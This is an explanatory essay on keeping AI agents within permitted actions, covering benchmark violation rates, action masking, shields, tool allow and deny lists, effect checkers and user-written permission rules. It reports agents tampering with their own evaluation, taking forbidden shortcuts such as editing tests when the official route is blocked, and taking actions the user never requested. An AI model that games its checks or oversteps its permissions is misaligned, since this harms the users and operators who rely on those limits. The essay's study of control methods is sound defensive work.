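What happens after an agent gives up may matter a great deal. GPT-4o abandoned the task in 52.1% of its rounds, which is presumably what a supervisor would want if the only working tool is forbidden, but this only led to the next pressure message. The argument that an agent can always decline an added option depends on the agent having to decline only once. An agent that keeps getting the same offer, with no permitted way to end the conversation, has to decline every time.

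The two most similar conditions are the blocked-route condition in the later study (17.6%) and the no-pressure condition in the earlier one (18.6%). In both, the agent can finish only by doing something forbidden. The similarity of the figures may well be a coincidence, because the models, harms and run lengths all differ.

The studies' results on pressure also seem to conflict. Describing success as critical made no difference in the office tasks, while the pressure messages apparently had a large effect on some models in the earlier benchmark. Both results may be right, because the researchers raised the stakes in the office tasks only when the official route was open, and an agent that can succeed honestly has no need to cheat, however much depends on the result. None of the eight variants combined high stakes with a blocked route, where we expect pressure to matter most.

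### Low rates over many runs

A 1% or 2% rate of forbidden actions may be acceptable for a single run but not for a company that runs an agent all day. If each run independently has a probability p of including a forbidden action, the probability that at least one of n runs includes one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to an invented rate of 0.1% and to two rates from the office tasks without the three artefacts: 1.9% for a clear prohibition with the official route open, and 16.7% with the route blocked.

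| Rate per run | At least one in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.9% | 17% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 16.7% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The assumption of independence is doubtful because the shortcuts were concentrated in a few tasks. If an agent always breaks the rules in one kind of task and never in any other, and that kind makes up 2% of a test, its average violation rate is 2%. But the rate a company sees could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how often it assigns that kind of task. The rate in situations like a user's own is therefore more informative to them than the average, and it may be most useful to know how often the permitted route fails.

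An agent's true rate of shortcuts is also uncertain when its count is zero. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. An agent with a true rate of 1.8%, or about 18 in every 1,000 runs, would still have about a 5% chance of taking none in 168 independent runs. The test therefore cannot rule out rates a little below 1.8%.

These figures also weight every violation equally. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that does 10,000 jobs will break the rules about ten times. The finance department can reverse a transfer of credits between teams, but a single violation that nobody can reverse may do more harm than the other 9,999 jobs did good.

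## Can staying within the permitted set be guaranteed?

An agent trained to show restraint can still break rules in a new situation, and even low rates of rule-breaking add up over many runs. A company may not want to rely on that restraint, and could instead use a separate program to remove every forbidden action from the agent's options. This works whatever the agent has learned, but only if the program removes the right actions.

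### Masking

The simplest kind of removal is *action masking*, which designers have long used to stop game-playing agents from wasting turns on moves the rules don't allow. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates it with an agent that gives each of four actions a score of 1. Under the logit rule, each action then has a probability of 0.25. If the third action is invalid, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the rule. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

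Masking also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent takes the first of four actions and earns a reward. Without a mask, training changes the four scores in proportion to +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the third action masked, the changes are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Because the masked action's score doesn't change, the agent doesn't learn to avoid that action.

Huang and Ontañón tested this in a simple resource-collecting strategy game. Agents with a mask scored 40 on all four sizes of map. Agents that could make invalid moves, but received a penalty for them, averaged at most 1 point on the three larger maps. The researchers then removed the mask from trained agents, which amounts to adding options. In games of at most 200 steps, these agents chose an invalid unit about 64 times per game on the smallest map and 165 times on the second largest, and their scores fell to about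 34 and 17. Invalid moves in this game only waste time, but forbidden actions in other settings might do harm.

The mask in these experiments was also incomplete. It covered the choice of units but not every detail of a command, so the masked agents could still make some invalid moves.

According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), when an agent trained without a mask learns to avoid an invalid action in one situation, it can also become much less likely to take that action in situations it has never visited, where the action may be valid.

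### Shielding

An action can be harmless in itself and still make a later disaster unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, deal with this by computing a *shield* in advance:

1. The designers write a safety rule in a formal language that can describe sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows".
2. They build a rough model of everything the environment might do.
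3. A program finds the safe states, meaning those from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the environment does.
4. At each step, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another safe state.

Their example is a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, to limit wear, must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. If no water is flowing out, opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100 before the agent may close it again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the level is still below the limit at that point.

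Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows. The shield always leaves at least one action available and blocks only actions that, according to the model, could lead to a violation. The proof would not apply if water could flow in at 3 litres a second, and opening the valve at 93 litres could then bring the level to 102.

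Newer methods learn the model from data, which makes the guarantee statistical. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves guarantees such as 99% confidence that the agent will keep to the rule with a probability of at least 95% (these numbers are invented). The shield also permits every policy that is safe under the learned model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield while the agent works. This creates a conflict between safety and exploration, because improving the model may require data on actions that the shield currently blocks.

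A shield can also supply the mask. At every training step, the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the agent which actions are allowed.

### What the guarantee covers

Let S be the agent's option set and P its permitted set. If a filter removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, the agent chooses from S ∩ P, the actions that belong to both sets. Adding a forbidden action x makes no difference to this:

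(S ∪ {x}) ∩ P = S ∩ P

If P is right and the filter is complete, the agent therefore never takes a forbidden action, whatever it has learned. The proof that added options never harm a maximiser needed a fixed complete ranking, but this proof needs no assumptions about how the agent chooses. The result holds even if the agent has a faulty reward, overestimates unfamiliar actions or picks at random.

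A filter can also act after the agent has chosen, by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one. The agent still stays within P, but the added action can now make the result worse. Suppose the software agent values editing the tests at 10, repairing the program at 8 and doing nothing at 0. Without the option to edit the tests, it would repair the program. Once it has that option, it tries to edit them, and if the filter always substitutes doing nothing, the program stays broken. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the agent submit a ranking, from which the filter takes the first safe action, which here would be repairing the program.

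Even if a filter removes a tool before a language model chooses, a description of that tool left in the prompt might affect how the model chooses among the others, as irrelevant options did in the experiments on sorting texts. It is therefore safer to remove the description too.

The filter also has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an agent whose unsafe choices are always replaced never has to learn to avoid them.

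### Lists of allowed and forbidden tools

For agents that use software tools, the filter is often a list. It can name the allowed tools and block everything else, or name the forbidden tools and let everything else through. The two kinds of list can have the same effect until someone adds a tool, which the first kind blocks by default and the second allows.

Suppose an agent has 20 tools, all of them harmless, and an update adds five more, two of which are harmful.

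| Type of list | Usable before the update | Usable just after it | Usable after a correct review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | 20 | 20 | 23 |
| Forbidden tools | 20 | 25, including two harmful ones | 23 |

With a list of allowed tools, the agent can't use any of the five until someone approves them, so it goes without three useful tools in the meantime. If it has a list of forbidden tools instead, it can use all five until someone objects. Both lists give the same result after a correct review, so the choice between them matters only for tools that nobody has reviewed yet.

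Whether it costs more to keep out useful tools or to let in harmful ones depends on the tools. Suppose three new tools are useful and two are harmful. Each useful tool saves $50 a day, and the agent does 100 jobs a day and uses each harmful tool in 0.1% of them. Making all five tools wait for approval loses $150 a day in savings. Allowing all five immediately leads to an average of 0.2 harmful uses a day, which costs more than waiting if each harmful use costs more than $750. A company that cannot put a limit on the possible harm has a strong reason to allow only tools on an approved list.

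A third possibility is to ask a person about anything new. Yan (2026) built a program that does this when none of the user's rules applies to a tool (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), but in the accompanying experiment, actions outside the rules' four categories ran automatically.

### Names and effects

A list of tool names controls what an agent does only if the names match what the tools do. Yan's program uses a language model to sort tools into categories, such as sending or deleting, based on their names, descriptions and the inputs they accept. When Yan simulated a rule against each category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and stopped 4% of the tools outside it. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. If the two harmful tools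 in the example each had an independent 14% chance of getting past such a rule, there would be a 26% chance that at least one did.

Better labels would not entirely solve this, because one tool can have many effects. An email tool can send a lunch invitation or a confidential contract, and the program labels the tool regardless of the message's content. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

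Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, propose checking the effects of each action instead, such as whether it changes the agent's own evaluation or reads a secret. The operator sets a limit on the permitted effects, and the agent has no means of changing either the limit or the checker. They prove that

P(some action exceeds the limit) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃

Here d₁ is the chance that the checker underestimates an effect during the run, d₂ the chance that the surrounding software fails, and d₃ the chance that something replaces the record of what the operator authorised. The bound holds whatever the agent has learned, even if it is wrong. In tests, software agents without the check tried to tamper with their own evaluation in every run of the hardest task. No forbidden effect occurred in runs with the check.

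The difficult part is d₁, which has to cover any action the agent might propose. An average error rate from a test is not enough, because an agent that keeps learning may come to propose actions that differ from those in the test. Small chances of error on each action also add up over a long run, just as low rates of rule-breaking do. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to build a sound checker for an open-ended set of actions, such as all possible computer commands. Their theorem is still useful because it reduces the problem to checking a fixed program rather than a changing agent.

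### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Two permitted actions can have a forbidden result when an agent takes both. Qin and colleagues give the example of reading a secret and sending data over a network. An agent may need to do each for its work, but sending the secret leaks it. Checking each action separately misses the leak because neither action exceeds the limit. Their checker therefore has to treat the flow of secret data to the network as a separate effect that only the combination has.

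This makes even harmless additions harder to review. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and adding the three harmless tools raises that to 253. A reviewer who approves each of the three separately has checked none of the 63 new pairs, let alone longer sequences. A shield's rule can apply to whole sequences of actions, so a shield can handle such cases if its rule covers them. But someone has to think of the dangerous combination, or at least describe the result the agent must avoid.

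### When users write the rules

A filter that works perfectly can still enforce the wrong set. In Yan's experiment, 113 participants, none of them software professionals, decided what to permit an AI assistant to do as they supervised it through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages.

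One group of users approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
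|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything individually | 60% | 18.0 | 40% |
| Model reviews first | 54% | 10.0 | 46% |
| Writes rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 67% |

Writing rules led to less protection. After adjustment, the third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the first (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the third and second groups was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

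The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and an "ask" rule removes no action from the option set. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. "Never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

Yan cannot say why people who wrote rules approved more, because they saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask" and the groups' procedures differed in several ways. Yan also recruited some of the third group later and did not assign them randomly, although excluding them gave a similar result. The day was simulated, so nobody risked real money or data.

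It is also debatable whether these approvals were failures. If users determine the permitted set, an action becomes permitted when a user approves it. Yan instead compares the actions with the original request, which did not include travel insurance. A filter can guarantee that the agent does nothing without the user's approval, but not that the user will approve only what the task needs.

### Learning which tools are needed

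A company could have a program learn the list instead of asking people to write it. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal AI agents. OpenClaw gave an agent 15 tools for summarising a document, but the agent used only one. Their program, AgentWarden, estimates what kind of task the agent has, tells it about only some of the tools and blocks the others.

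Across 100 tasks, AgentWarden reduced the average number of available tools from 13.0 to 4.5, while the agent used about one tool with or without it. On a separate benchmark, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 90.7% to 89.7%. Handwritten rules alone reduced the number of tools to 5.8, so most of the reduction did not depend on learning.

The learned part also failed. Its training rewarded completing tasks and offering few unused tools, but both trained versions ended up offering only a memory search tool for every kind of task, and AgentWarden had to fall back on its handwritten rules. Sidik and Rokach blame the simulated training environment, in which the agent always used a fixed share of whatever tools it had. A faulty reward can therefore spoil a learned filter as well as a learned agent. A separate learned classifier blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write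 files.

An agent with only a memory search may be unable to do its job without breaking a rule. The proof for shields shows that some safe action remains, but not that this action is useful. In the office tasks, blocking the official route made agents break the rules more often. A complete filter would prevent these violations but leave the work unfinished. The permitted set should therefore include a way to stop and report the problem.

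### Prohibition or learned restraint

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares a fixed prohibition with restraint that an agent learns from experience. In its model, many copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Each time, people reward one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it survive and reproduce.

Suppose people never reward breaking the rule, and the agent starts with no view either way. After n occasions, it still breaks the rule with probability 1/(n + 2), which falls towards zero but never reaches it. The next table compares this agent with one that starts out very strongly expecting people to want the rule followed, and with one that is prohibited from breaking it. The last column assumes that the rule is mistaken and people want the agent to break it 5% of the time.

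| Type of restraint | Expected violations in 139 occasions if the rule is right | Chance that a group of 100 copies survives 139 occasions if it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no initial view | 4.5 | 92% |
| Learned, strong initial view | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.1% |

The prohibition prevents every violation, but a mistaken one eliminates the whole group the first time people want the forbidden action, which happens after 20 occasions on average. This seems too harsh for real companies, which could correct the rule after a wrong refusal. Brennan and colleagues also show that always refusing can be the best policy even when people occasionally want the action, if the agent loses only some of its copies by refusing. They favour prohibitions where the right conduct is well established and violations are serious, and learning where people's judgements are uncertain or may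 change.

Later training can also undo learned restraint. Suppose an agent starts with no preference, gets 100 lessons in following the rule, and then trains where only the task earns rewards. The agent becomes as likely to break the rule as to follow it after 100 further occasions, but a first violation is more likely than not within 12. In experiments with small neural networks, those that trained only on their newest experience broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four such occasions per situation. A network that replayed its whole history broke it only 12% of the time after 21 occasions per situation. Language models may behave differently, but a prohibition outside the agent doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

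A company can use both kinds of protection, although training an agent behind a filter may leave it with little restraint of its own. Suppose a filter misses 14% of forbidden actions. An agent that attempts a forbidden action in 2% of its runs would succeed in about 0.3% of them, while an agent that attempts a forbidden action in half of its runs would succeed in 7%. These figures assume the filter is equally likely to miss any forbidden action the agent attempts.
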